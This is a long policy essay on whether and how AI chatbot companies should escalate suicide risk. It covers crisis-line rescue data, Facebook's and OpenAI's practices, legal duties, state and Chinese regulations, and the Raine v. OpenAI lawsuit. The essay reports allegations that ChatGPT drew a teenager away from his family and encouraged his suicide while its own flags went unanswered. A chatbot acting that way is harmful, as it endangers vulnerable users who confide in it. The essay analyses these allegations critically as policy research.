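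Limbic's Unpacked was the first AI-led mental health product in the FDA's digital device pilot. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind, a behavioural health company, joined at the same time, making four participants. The FDA plans to accept up to 40, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The pilot should produce useful evidence on clinicians who supervise AI therapy, but perhaps little on acute crises, because it excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients.

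In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA paper rates risk on two scales: how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, and how independently the device acts. The levels of independence are giving information, recommending an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. On these scales, a program that suggests a coping exercise would rank far below one that decides by itself whether to send an alert about a suicidal patient.

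The paper also suggests that clinicians could audit samples of a device's output after its release. The FDA may accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. If audits were the only monitoring, the trade would be risky for a device that suicidal patients might use, because no one would be watching when the first patients encountered a fault.

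The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that comments closed on October 19 and that patients, care providers and device makers had sent hundreds. At the end of September, the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries. Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from the maker of a mental health app.

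## Sending help without the user's consent

Suppose Dana ignores a phone number, turns down a counsellor, leaves Trusted Contact switched off, and then writes that she is about to attempt suicide. A service that had her address could still send responders there against her wishes. People who work in suicide prevention disagree about whether it should.

### Why a service might override a refusal

The main argument for a visit is that it may save someone who will later be glad to be alive. This depends on the wish to die being temporary, and it often is. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* describes the suicidal process as having limited periods of acute intensity. In 1978, the psychologist Richard Seiden reported on 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide in California between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had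 died of natural causes. However, they were stopped by someone on the spot, which is much easier than finding a stranger from a chat log.

Someone who refuses help at the height of a crisis may also not be making a considered decision. *Patterns of Signs* cites neuroscience research suggesting that suicidal states can impair a person's ability to identify and describe emotions. But if that is right, a reviewer who has only the person's own words should also be less confident in judging the danger.

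Once an attempt has begun, the decision to send help no longer depends on a prediction, because an injured person needs medical care. American crisis lines used to intervene too rarely in such cases. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for the organisation that runs 988, describes a study in which researchers listened to crisis calls in 2003 and 2004. In 33 of the calls, an attempt was in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to only 6 of these callers. Another 8 changed their minds during the call, but in 10 cases the counsellor started no rescue. These findings led the network to write guidelines for callers at imminent risk. In a 2012 study, counsellors sent emergency services in 77% of attempts in progress, and in nearly half of all such attempts they did so without the caller's cooperation.

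Supporters also point out that clinicians already break confidentiality when they believe a patient's life is in immediate danger. But a clinician has usually met the patient, can ask more questions and may know a relative to ring first. A reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript and perhaps ten minutes to decide. So although the comparison shows that confidentiality can have limits, it doesn't show that a reviewer could judge well when to break it.

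### How often crisis lines do it

988 policy requires counsellors to contact emergency services only as a last resort, when an attempt is in progress or when a person at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to keep themselves safe. The largest set of figures Drapeau reports covers nearly 2 million calls from October 2019 to September 2023, most made before the 988 number opened.

| Emergency services sent | Calls | Share of all calls | Compared with the number of imminent-risk calls |
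|---|---|---|---|
| With the caller's consent | 16,779 | 0.9% | 25.3% |
| Without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| Responders could not find the person | 5,578 | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| Total | 38,759 | 2.0% | 58.5% |

Involuntary rescue is therefore rare among all callers but common among those whom counsellors judge to be in the greatest danger. The last column is approximate because centres reported rescues and imminent-risk calls separately, and some rescues may have followed calls not classed as imminent-risk. Many centres reported no data.

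Responders failed to find the person in about one in seven dispatches to people who had spoken to a counsellor on a crisis phone line. A chatbot company would often know less than a crisis line about where its user was.

The rate also depends on who answers. In a 2007 sample from four centres, one sent emergency services after 0.5% of calls and another after 8.5%. Some of this gap may reflect differences between callers, but Drapeau finds the definition of imminent risk imprecise. He quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who wrote that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". If trained counsellors who can question the caller disagree this much, reviewers who only read transcripts would probably disagree at least as much.

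Calls from a third party, such as a worried relative, show what might happen if a company rang about a user. Between April and September 2021, counsellors at 163 centres sent help without consent in 28.3% of third-party calls about someone at imminent risk and with consent in 16.0%. When the person at risk was the caller, counsellors sent help without consent in 25.8% of calls and with consent in 26.4%. The difference is unsurprising, since a counsellor cannot easily get consent from someone who is not on the line, as would be the case if a company called about Dana.

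Even a low rate of involuntary rescue can affect many people. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to crisis centres between July 2022 and September 2025. If 0.8% of them led to an involuntary rescue, there would have been roughly 150,000 rescues.

### What happens after responders arrive

Very little is known about whether these rescues work. The 988 figures show how often responders were dispatched, but not how many people survived. They also do not distinguish between police and paramedics, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* points out.

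Studies of crisis lines as a whole do not isolate the effect of sending help without consent. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) covers a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that suicides among young Americans were 11% below the projected number in the two and a half years after 988 opened. That is encouraging, but the effect could come from ordinary conversations, from rescues or from something else that changed at the same time. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% ended well, meaning that the counsellor resolved the problem or referred the caller to local care. This measure does not cover what happened after the call, and the reviewers judged the study to be at high risk of bias.

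The dangers of an unwanted visit are better documented, though nobody seems to have measured how often harm follows a call from a crisis line. In the United States, police often respond to mental health emergencies, and *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites studies in which their involvement led to arrests, injuries and shootings. An officer who expects a violent scene may frighten someone who only needed to talk. Saltz and Leibowicz note that the risk is higher for some minority groups.

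The visit may end in a hospital stay that the person does not want. *A Danger to Self and Others*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, estimates the effects of such stays using differences in how readily doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commit patients. Among patients whom some doctors would have committed and others would have released, being committed nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The people a company found through their messages would include many such borderline cases. The result does not apply to clear emergencies, where the doctors would have agreed.

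False alarms make all of this worse, because if responders visited everyone the imaginary detector flagged, seven in eight visits would go to people who had shown no explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Human reviewers would remove most of these errors but still could not tell which of the remaining people were about to act.

*The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. It draws mainly on the accounts of people who sought help. These accounts are good evidence that unwanted rescues do harm, but not of how often, and they cannot include anyone who died without a rescue. Drapeau told CBS News that he was not sure involuntary interventions could be abolished completely, because some callers have already injured themselves.

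### Sending a mobile crisis team instead

Much of the objection is to sending the police, and a mobile crisis team could go instead. These teams of social workers, nurses, therapists or psychiatrists travel to the person, try to calm the situation and decide whether more help is needed. Drapeau recommends prioritizing them over emergency services when someone has to visit in person.

NRI (2025), a research institute that works with state mental health agencies, reports that crisis centre staff in one American state resolved 78 of every 100 contacts themselves, while about 21 needed a mobile team. The teams settled 72% of their cases without more intensive care and took another 20% to a short-stay crisis service. Of every 100 contacts, the teams would therefore have settled about 15 where the person was and taken about 4 to the crisis service.

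These figures don't show that a mobile team would do better than the police with the same person, since dispatchers probably send teams to the calmer cases. A team also can't replace an ambulance when someone is injured. Trans Lifeline notes that teams sometimes bring police officers with them or call them after arriving. Using a mobile team doesn't solve the problem of consent either, since some counsellors in the 2012 study of crisis calls sent one without the person's agreement.

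Another limit is that a mobile team may not be available. Thirty-three states require mobile teams to report data, according to NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes* (2026), but that does not guarantee that a team is free at one in the morning. Extra federal money that several states have used for these services ends in 2027, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *In-State Call Answer Rates for 988 Lifeline*.

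A chatbot company in the United States could call 988 about a user instead of calling the police. A trained counsellor would then decide what to do, and in many places could send a mobile team. This would work only if the company could supply a phone number or an address.

### What Facebook's programme did and did not show

Facebook has already tried something similar on a very large scale. In 2017, it began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. Previously, it had relied on users to report their friends. The software also read the comments, because a friend asking whether someone is all right can be a better sign of danger than the post itself. Trained staff reviewed what the software flagged and could show the user support options or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact emergency services near the user. Facebook did not use the software in the European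 Union, where data protection law is stricter.

In November 2017, Facebook reported more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. A year later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it had helped responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide. Meta's figure for 2025, which covers both Facebook and Instagram, is more than 19,000 contacts with emergency services. That is over five times the 2018 figure, although the company may have counted differently.

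Facebook does not seem to have published how many people were really in danger, how many went to hospital, how many visits went badly or how many people were alive a year later. In 2019, the psychiatrist John Torous and the statistician Ian Barnett argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that the programme resembled medical research without the openness that medicine requires. The legal scholar Mason Marks warned that it could lead to needless police visits and hospital stays, and called for outside oversight.

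A case that the New York Times reported in December 2018 shows why outcomes matter. Facebook called the police in an Ohio town about a woman's post. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. He told her she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an assessment. This may have saved her life or been a frightening mistake, but Facebook would have counted her as a person reached in either case.

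The programme did show that a company can combine automated flags, human review and calls to local responders in many countries. But a chatbot company would have a harder task, because a Facebook post often comes with a real name, a home town and friends to ask about the person, while a ChatGPT account may have little more than an email address. People also write posts for others to read, whereas many users tell a chatbot things because they expect nobody else to read them.

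### OpenAI's policy on self-harm and the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) announced that human reviewers might refer imminent threats of serious harm to other people to the police. But the company said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", citing the privacy of conversations with ChatGPT.

The distinction is reasonable up to a point. A possible victim of violence has not agreed to the risk and may not know about it, while in Dana's case the privacy and the life at stake are both hers. Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive expanded on the privacy argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. But doctors can break confidentiality to save a patient's life, so the comparison does not support a complete ban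 on disclosure. Altman accepted that there would be exceptions, and listed threats to someone's life among the risks that human reviewers might see.

The same post announced an exception for minors. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. Parents already make many decisions for their children, which makes the exception easier to defend than a similar rule for adults. But it depends on OpenAI knowing who is a minor. The company estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treats them as under 18 when it is unsure, so the exception could also apply to some adults.

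Contacting parents or the authorities depends on the alerts working. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that found failures in the parental alerts. If the system does not detect a teenager's distress, OpenAI will not contact the parents or the authorities.

OpenAI does not seem to have changed its policy for adults since. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says OpenAI will notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and advice to seek emergency help in the most serious cases, but does not mention notifying the police.

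OpenAI does now contact the police regularly about violence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave no breakdown by country or result and no earlier figure for comparison. A first safety report is due in early 2027, but it will have the same gap as Facebook's numbers unless it includes what happened after the referrals.

Extending these referrals to suicide would require a much larger operation. Roughly 1.5 million people a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI sent help without consent to 0.8% of them, the same share as for all 988 calls, it would do so for about 12,000 people a week, compared with about 15 referrals a week for violence. These users differ from 988 callers, so the true need could be much higher or lower.

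OpenAI would also have to find the right responders in time. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raises the question of which police force would receive a referral, since OpenAI would need the user's location to contact local police. Rijo describes a Brazilian case involving alleged threats to others. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. That route may be quick enough for a plot that develops over two months, but not for someone who may act within the hour.

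Police who are already looking for someone can also ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. The company received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Such requests can help only if someone outside the conversation already suspects an emergency.

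### Whether people would stop telling chatbots

Another objection to active rescue is that people who fear a police visit will stop mentioning suicide. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. CBS News gives a much lower figure for the same poll, about one in five. Either figure is far above the real rate of involuntary rescue, so the policy may deter many more people than it is used on.

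The public reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement is consistent with this. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger, which arose even though the company had ruled out referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. But angry comments do not show that people changed what they wrote to ChatGPT, and it has gained users since.

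The best evidence on what people at risk want comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026). It surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had had a mental health problem in the past year. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that time, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

The participants imagined telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and ranked six possible responses. The most popular was for the chatbot to acknowledge what they had said and then show standard crisis resources. They disagreed about being connected to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

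The researchers then calculated a score for each participant. Three of the responses gave crisis resources or a connection to a human, and the other three kept the chatbot engaged with the user. The score is the average rank of the engaging responses minus the average rank of the responses that gave resources or a human connection. It runs from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a human.

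| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

So support for escalation was weakest among the people most likely to need it. A company that surveyed all its users would mostly hear from people at lower risk, and might build a system that people in danger try to avoid.

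People at high risk in the survey were close to indifferent to human help on average (+0.07), which does not show that they reject it, and some of them probably wanted a human very much. The survey did not measure attitudes to active rescue, such as sending police to someone's home, and its score for human help combines being given a crisis line number with being connected to a person. The situation was also hypothetical, and people may want something else during a real crisis.

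It is also unclear why the preference weakens as risk rises. Some participants may have had bad experiences in hospital, some may have called crisis lines without success, and for some the reluctance may be part of being suicidal. People who favour rescue could treat this last kind of reluctance as a symptom to override. Their opponents could reply that reluctance will affect what people tell a chatbot, whatever its cause.

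Fear of consequences was rarely the main reason participants used a chatbot. About a fifth (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, including one whose husband had Alzheimer's disease and would have had nobody to look after him if the participant went into hospital. But only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason. Far more (62.4%) did not want to burden or worry another person. Sending help without consent could also make this concern worse, since a police visit at night is likely to worry a family more than a phone call would.

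A simple model shows how much depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that a service sends responders to a share r of the people who tell it they are in danger, and that a share s of these visits prevents a death. Because of this policy, a share q of people in danger stop telling the chatbot. For a share t of those people, the conversation would have prevented a death. The policy saves as many lives as it costs when

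(1 − q) × r × s = q × t

which gives

q = rs ÷ (rs + t)

If r is 2%, s is 5% and t is 1%, then q is about 9%, so the policy would do more harm than good if it stopped more than one person in eleven from confiding in the chatbot. If t is only 0.1%, the limit rises to 50%. The strength of the objection about lost disclosures therefore depends on how much good the conversations do. People who stop confiding in a chatbot lose little if it only repeats a phone number, but a lot if it would have persuaded them to ring a friend. The values are invented, and the model leaves out the harm to people who get a needless visit.

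Companies could learn something about q by watching whether disclosures fall after a policy change, but they could not easily tell apart people who have gone silent and people who have recovered.

Whatever a company's policy on sending help without consent, it should tell users before they confide in the chatbot. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated the importance of openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5, above emotional warmth. A hidden policy might deter fewer people at first, but others would learn from each unexpected police visit not to trust the service.

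### Asking for consent in advance

Some of the conflict disappears if the user decides beforehand whether help may be sent. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. In psychiatry, a person can write an advance directive while well, setting out what should happen in a crisis. Trusted Contact is a modest version of this idea for chatbots, since an alert can go only to a person the user has already named.

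Chatbot companies are in a better position than crisis lines to ask for an emergency contact. A hotline cannot collect one before someone calls, as *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains, and a person in crisis may not tolerate the questions. Most chatbot users have an account and come back many times, so a company could ask when they are not in crisis.

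The service could also ask for more than one name. While she is calm, Dana might decide that it should try her sister first, that a mobile crisis team may come if her sister does not answer, and that the police may come only if Dana has already hurt herself. She could store her address to be used only for sending help. In a crisis, a reviewer would then have her instructions and would not have to guess what she would want. This might also suit people who hate the idea of burdening a relative, because they could choose a professional instead.

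Dana might change her mind during the crisis. OpenAI lets users remove their trusted contact at any time, which protects their freedom but also lets them end the arrangement when they most need it. Delaying any change by a day would prevent this, but it would also bind users with good reason to withdraw, such as one whose trusted contact had become violent. The company could let users choose between immediate and delayed changes when they enrol. Under either option, they could still remove a named person at once and keep the rest of the plan.

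Many people at risk will never fill in such a form. For adults who have not consented, the evidence does not support sending police because of what a classifier or a reviewer finds in a chat. The easiest exception to justify is the one 988 already makes, for a suicide attempt in progress, though help can be sent only if someone knows where the person is.

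## Who has a legal duty to act

A company that learns Dana is in danger has few legal duties towards her. A therapist would have many more, having agreed to treat her. American courts and legislatures have begun to decide which of a therapist's duties, if any, a chatbot's provider should share. China already requires some providers to contact a third person.

### What a therapist owes a patient in danger

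A therapist must act as a reasonably careful professional with similar training would in the same circumstances. With a suicidal patient, this means assessing the risk competently and responding in proportion to it, such as with a safety plan, more frequent appointments, a call to a relative or admission to hospital. If Dana were a patient and died, her family could sue for malpractice. They would have to prove that the therapist fell below this standard and that proper care would probably have saved her.

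Because nobody predicts suicide well, a therapist who asked the right questions, recorded the answers and made a defensible decision will not normally be liable just because the decision turned out badly. A therapist who never asked has a much weaker defence. Many of the chatbots described earlier would fail this standard because they detected danger but did not ask about it.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* concerned a patient who was a danger to someone else, although people often assume it requires therapists to report suicidal patients. In 1969, the patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient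 poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state later limited this duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have different rules, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected a duty to warn in 1999.

A California appeal court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to suicide in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978). A patient's parents argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them that she might end her life. The court disagreed, partly because such warnings could damage the trust that treatment depends on. But it accepted that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take the preventive steps that good practice calls for.

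Dana's therapist would therefore have to take proper care of her, which could include calling her sister. Federal privacy rules allow, but do not require, such a call when the danger is serious and imminent and the sister could help prevent it. In California at least, therapists do not have a "*Tarasoff* duty" towards suicidal patients, though some people want AI companies to have one towards suicidal users.

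### Whether those duties could reach a chatbot company

American law does not usually require anyone to rescue a stranger, even when it would be easy. But courts can impose a duty to act on people who have a special relationship with the person in danger, have undertaken to help, or helped to create the danger.

A company may not have the special relationship with a chatbot user that a therapist has with a patient. The closest California precedent is probably *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), about a 24-year-old man who died by suicide after receiving counselling from his church's pastors. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, even if they know of the danger. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is even less of a therapist than a pastor. But the court also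 worried about discouraging people from offering free counselling, and that concern carries less weight for a company that sells subscriptions.

A Massachusetts case, *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), is more helpful to families. The state's highest court held that a university must take reasonable steps to protect a student if it actually knows of the student's stated plans for suicide or of a recent attempt. It should follow its suicide prevention protocol or, if it has none, help the student get clinical care. If the student refuses care, it should notify the student's emergency contact. These steps resemble an escalation pathway, and the court required them of an institution that was not treating the student. However, the court found that MIT had not breached this duty. A university is also much more involved in its students' lives than a software company is in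 its users' lives.

A company may also acquire a duty by offering help. Under a widely accepted rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness increases the danger or if the person comes to harm by relying on the promise. This fits the allegation that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would escalate imminent plans for suicide. Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) includes such a claim, called negligent undertaking. An awkward side effect of the rule is that a company can avoid this source of liability by not offering alerts or other protection.

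Most of the lawsuits rely on the third exception and treat the chatbot as a dangerous product. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) is typical. It alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and brings each claim under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. It also brings a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the family's own loss, and a survival action for claims the dead person could have brought. None of these seven claims is for failure to rescue.

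Product law can still lead to much the same result. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. One factor in the second test is whether a safer design was feasible. A family can therefore argue that a chatbot with a crisis detector but no way to alert anyone was defective, without having to show that the company was like a therapist. They would still have to prove that the defect caused the death, and courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

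### What the new laws require

Legislatures can settle some of this by requiring specific steps. The table compares four American state laws with the draft and final versions of China's rules.

| Law | Risk detection | Referral | Notification | A human in the conversation | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Implied by the duty to refer | Required | Not required | Not required | Yearly, to a state office |
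| New York, General Business Law, article 47 | Required | Required | Not required | Not required | None |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Required | Required | Not required | Optional | Yearly count of referrals on the operator's website |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | None | None | None | A licensed professional must conduct any therapy | None |
| China, December 2025 draft | Required | Encouragement to seek help | Required | Required if a user clearly raises suicide | Security assessment |
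| China, final Measures | Required | Encouragement to seek help | Required | Not required | Security assessment |

None of these laws requires a company to assess how serious the danger is or to send anyone to the user.

California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must publish details of the protocol, which must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The number of notices will be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that shows one to every sad user could issue as many as a chatbot that misses half of the users in danger. Operators also don't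 have to find out whether anyone called the crisis service.

New York's law took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It also leaves other legal duties in place, so an operator that showed every required notice could still face a negligence claim.

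Neither law clearly covers the chatbot Dana uses. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT arguably fits that definition, since many people use it for company. New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has a better argument that New York's law doesn't apply.

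Washington's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets operators use automated or human-mediated responses to refer users to crisis services. Oregon also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026. The PAUSE Act, the California bill with a two-step threshold, would require more than a referral. No federal statute seems to require a chatbot company to refer a suicidal user, notify a relative or send help.

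Illinois took a different approach in August 2025, when it barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals can use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Anything offered as therapy therefore carries a therapist's duties. But this does little for Dana, because the law does not seem to cover a general-purpose chatbot that does not claim to provide therapy.

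The Illinois law may even make detection harder. It bars professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this would stop a clinic from using software to check patients' overnight messages for suicidal thoughts. The legislature probably did not intend that, but a cautious clinic might still avoid such software.

### What survived from China's draft

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 with far stronger crisis provisions than any of the American laws. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the provisions include predefined responses, escalation to human operators, and contact with guardians or emergency contacts. If a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm, the draft required a human to take over the conversation, which this report calls a warm handoff.

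The final Interim Measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026, dropped the requirement for a human takeover but kept the duty to contact someone. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, article 13 requires a provider that discovers "extreme emotions" to respond with soothing words and encouragement to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 has users supply necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, when they register.

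The duty to notify covers adults as well as children, and it does not depend on the user's agreement at the time. It could solve the enrolment problem that limits Trusted Contact. In the earlier model, with 5% of users enrolled, an alert reached about 2 in every 100 people in danger in time. If everyone had to name a contact and the other invented values stayed the same, the figure would be

1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36

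or 36 in 100. The real gain would be smaller, because some users would enter a false number and others would stop mentioning suicide. Article 13 also has no exception for a user whose guardian is the cause of the distress. It tells providers to protect privacy, but does not specify how much the contact should learn, whether a person must review the case first or what to do if nobody answers.

Dropping the takeover rule was probably sensible. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it "a striking and logistically complicated requirement" and cited doubts from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law. A stranger's sudden appearance may make a crisis worse, because someone who chose to confide in software may feel exposed or betrayed if they learn that a person has been reading, and may leave the conversation when leaving is most dangerous.

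But the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues were divided on being connected to a human immediately, and every crisis line counsellor is a stranger too. The draft's main problem was that it made the takeover compulsory. If Dana could accept or refuse the counsellor, the objection would be much weaker. Requiring companies to offer a handoff would have kept much of the benefit, although they would still have had to pay for trained staff at night.

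### How Chinese companies have responded

Some companies have avoided the new duties by closing features. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, announced that they were suspending their AI agents. These features had let users create their own characters to talk to. According to *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), Yuanbao closed its feature on June 30, while Doubao and Qwen announced that theirs would close on July 15, the day the Measures took effect. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the main reasons were high compliance costs and uncertain risks. The Measures apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and Xue pointed out that people disagree about what counts as emotional.

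The Measures exclude question answering and work assistants that do not involve such interaction. People who lose their companion character may discuss their troubles with a general-purpose chatbot instead, and it is unclear whether its provider would have to contact anyone. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins also think the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

Companion apps that stayed open seem to have complied unevenly. The newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested the minors' modes of ten apps just before the Measures took effect. 何 (2026) reported in *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* that only one displayed a helpline when the tester expressed extreme emotions, while the others offered simple comfort. Most of the apps asked only for a phone verification code, so they had no guardian or emergency contact to notify.

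*给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) reports that by late August, EVE, MoMood and several other platforms had made identity checks compulsory and required adults to enter an emergency contact's phone number along with their name and identity number. But in a test of eight apps, 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026) found only two with compulsory identity checks, neither of which used facial recognition. One schoolgirl told the reporters that she had used her parents' and sister's identity numbers to open adult accounts. A contact number entered on such an account may not reach anyone who could help her.

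No published test seems to have checked the most important step, whether a provider contacts someone after a user says they intend to attempt suicide. Fines may be a weak incentive, since the maximum is 200,000 yuan (roughly $29,000) and applies only when someone has been harmed. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a service to stop, which a large company would probably fear more.

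### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the main American test of whether a company that detects danger must act on it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from his family and encouraged his suicide. No court has ruled on these claims.

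Edelson PC's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI's software scored Adam's messages while he was using ChatGPT and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. The parents allege that no human stepped in and that nobody told them. The law firm Tyson & Mendes calls this perhaps the most startling allegation in the case, because it means that OpenAI had the technical ability to intervene and did not use it.

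A single flag would have been weak evidence. The imaginary detector described earlier is right about one time in eight, which is odds of 1 to 7. But the same detector would make a second flag 95 times as likely for a user in danger as for one who was not. If its errors were independent, two flags would give odds of

(1 ÷ 7) × (0.95 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 13.6

to 1, or about 93%. In practice the errors are not independent, since a novelist writing about suicide could set off the detector again and again. Still, hundreds of flags on one account over several months would be a strong reason for a person to look. There would also have been plenty of time to do so.

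If the allegation is true, OpenAI could not easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because its own software had detected it. The parents could also argue more easily that a safer design was feasible, since the detector already existed and the company only had to connect it to people who could respond. OpenAI began alerting parents about a month after the lawsuit, which suggests that the connection was possible but does not show that it would have saved Adam.

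In its November 2025 defence, OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company pointed to its terms of use, which required teenagers to have a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

The misuse argument is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could expect some teenagers to ignore its terms. How much the 100 referrals help OpenAI depends on which standard the court applies. SB 243 now requires roughly this kind of repeated referral, although it was not in force when Adam died. A therapist, however, would be expected to try something else after making the same recommendation 100 times without result.

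The parents are seeking damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT, including notifying parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts and automatically ending conversations about self-harm. Notifying parents would involve another person, but ending the conversation could leave a teenager in crisis with nobody to talk to unless the service first connected them to a human.

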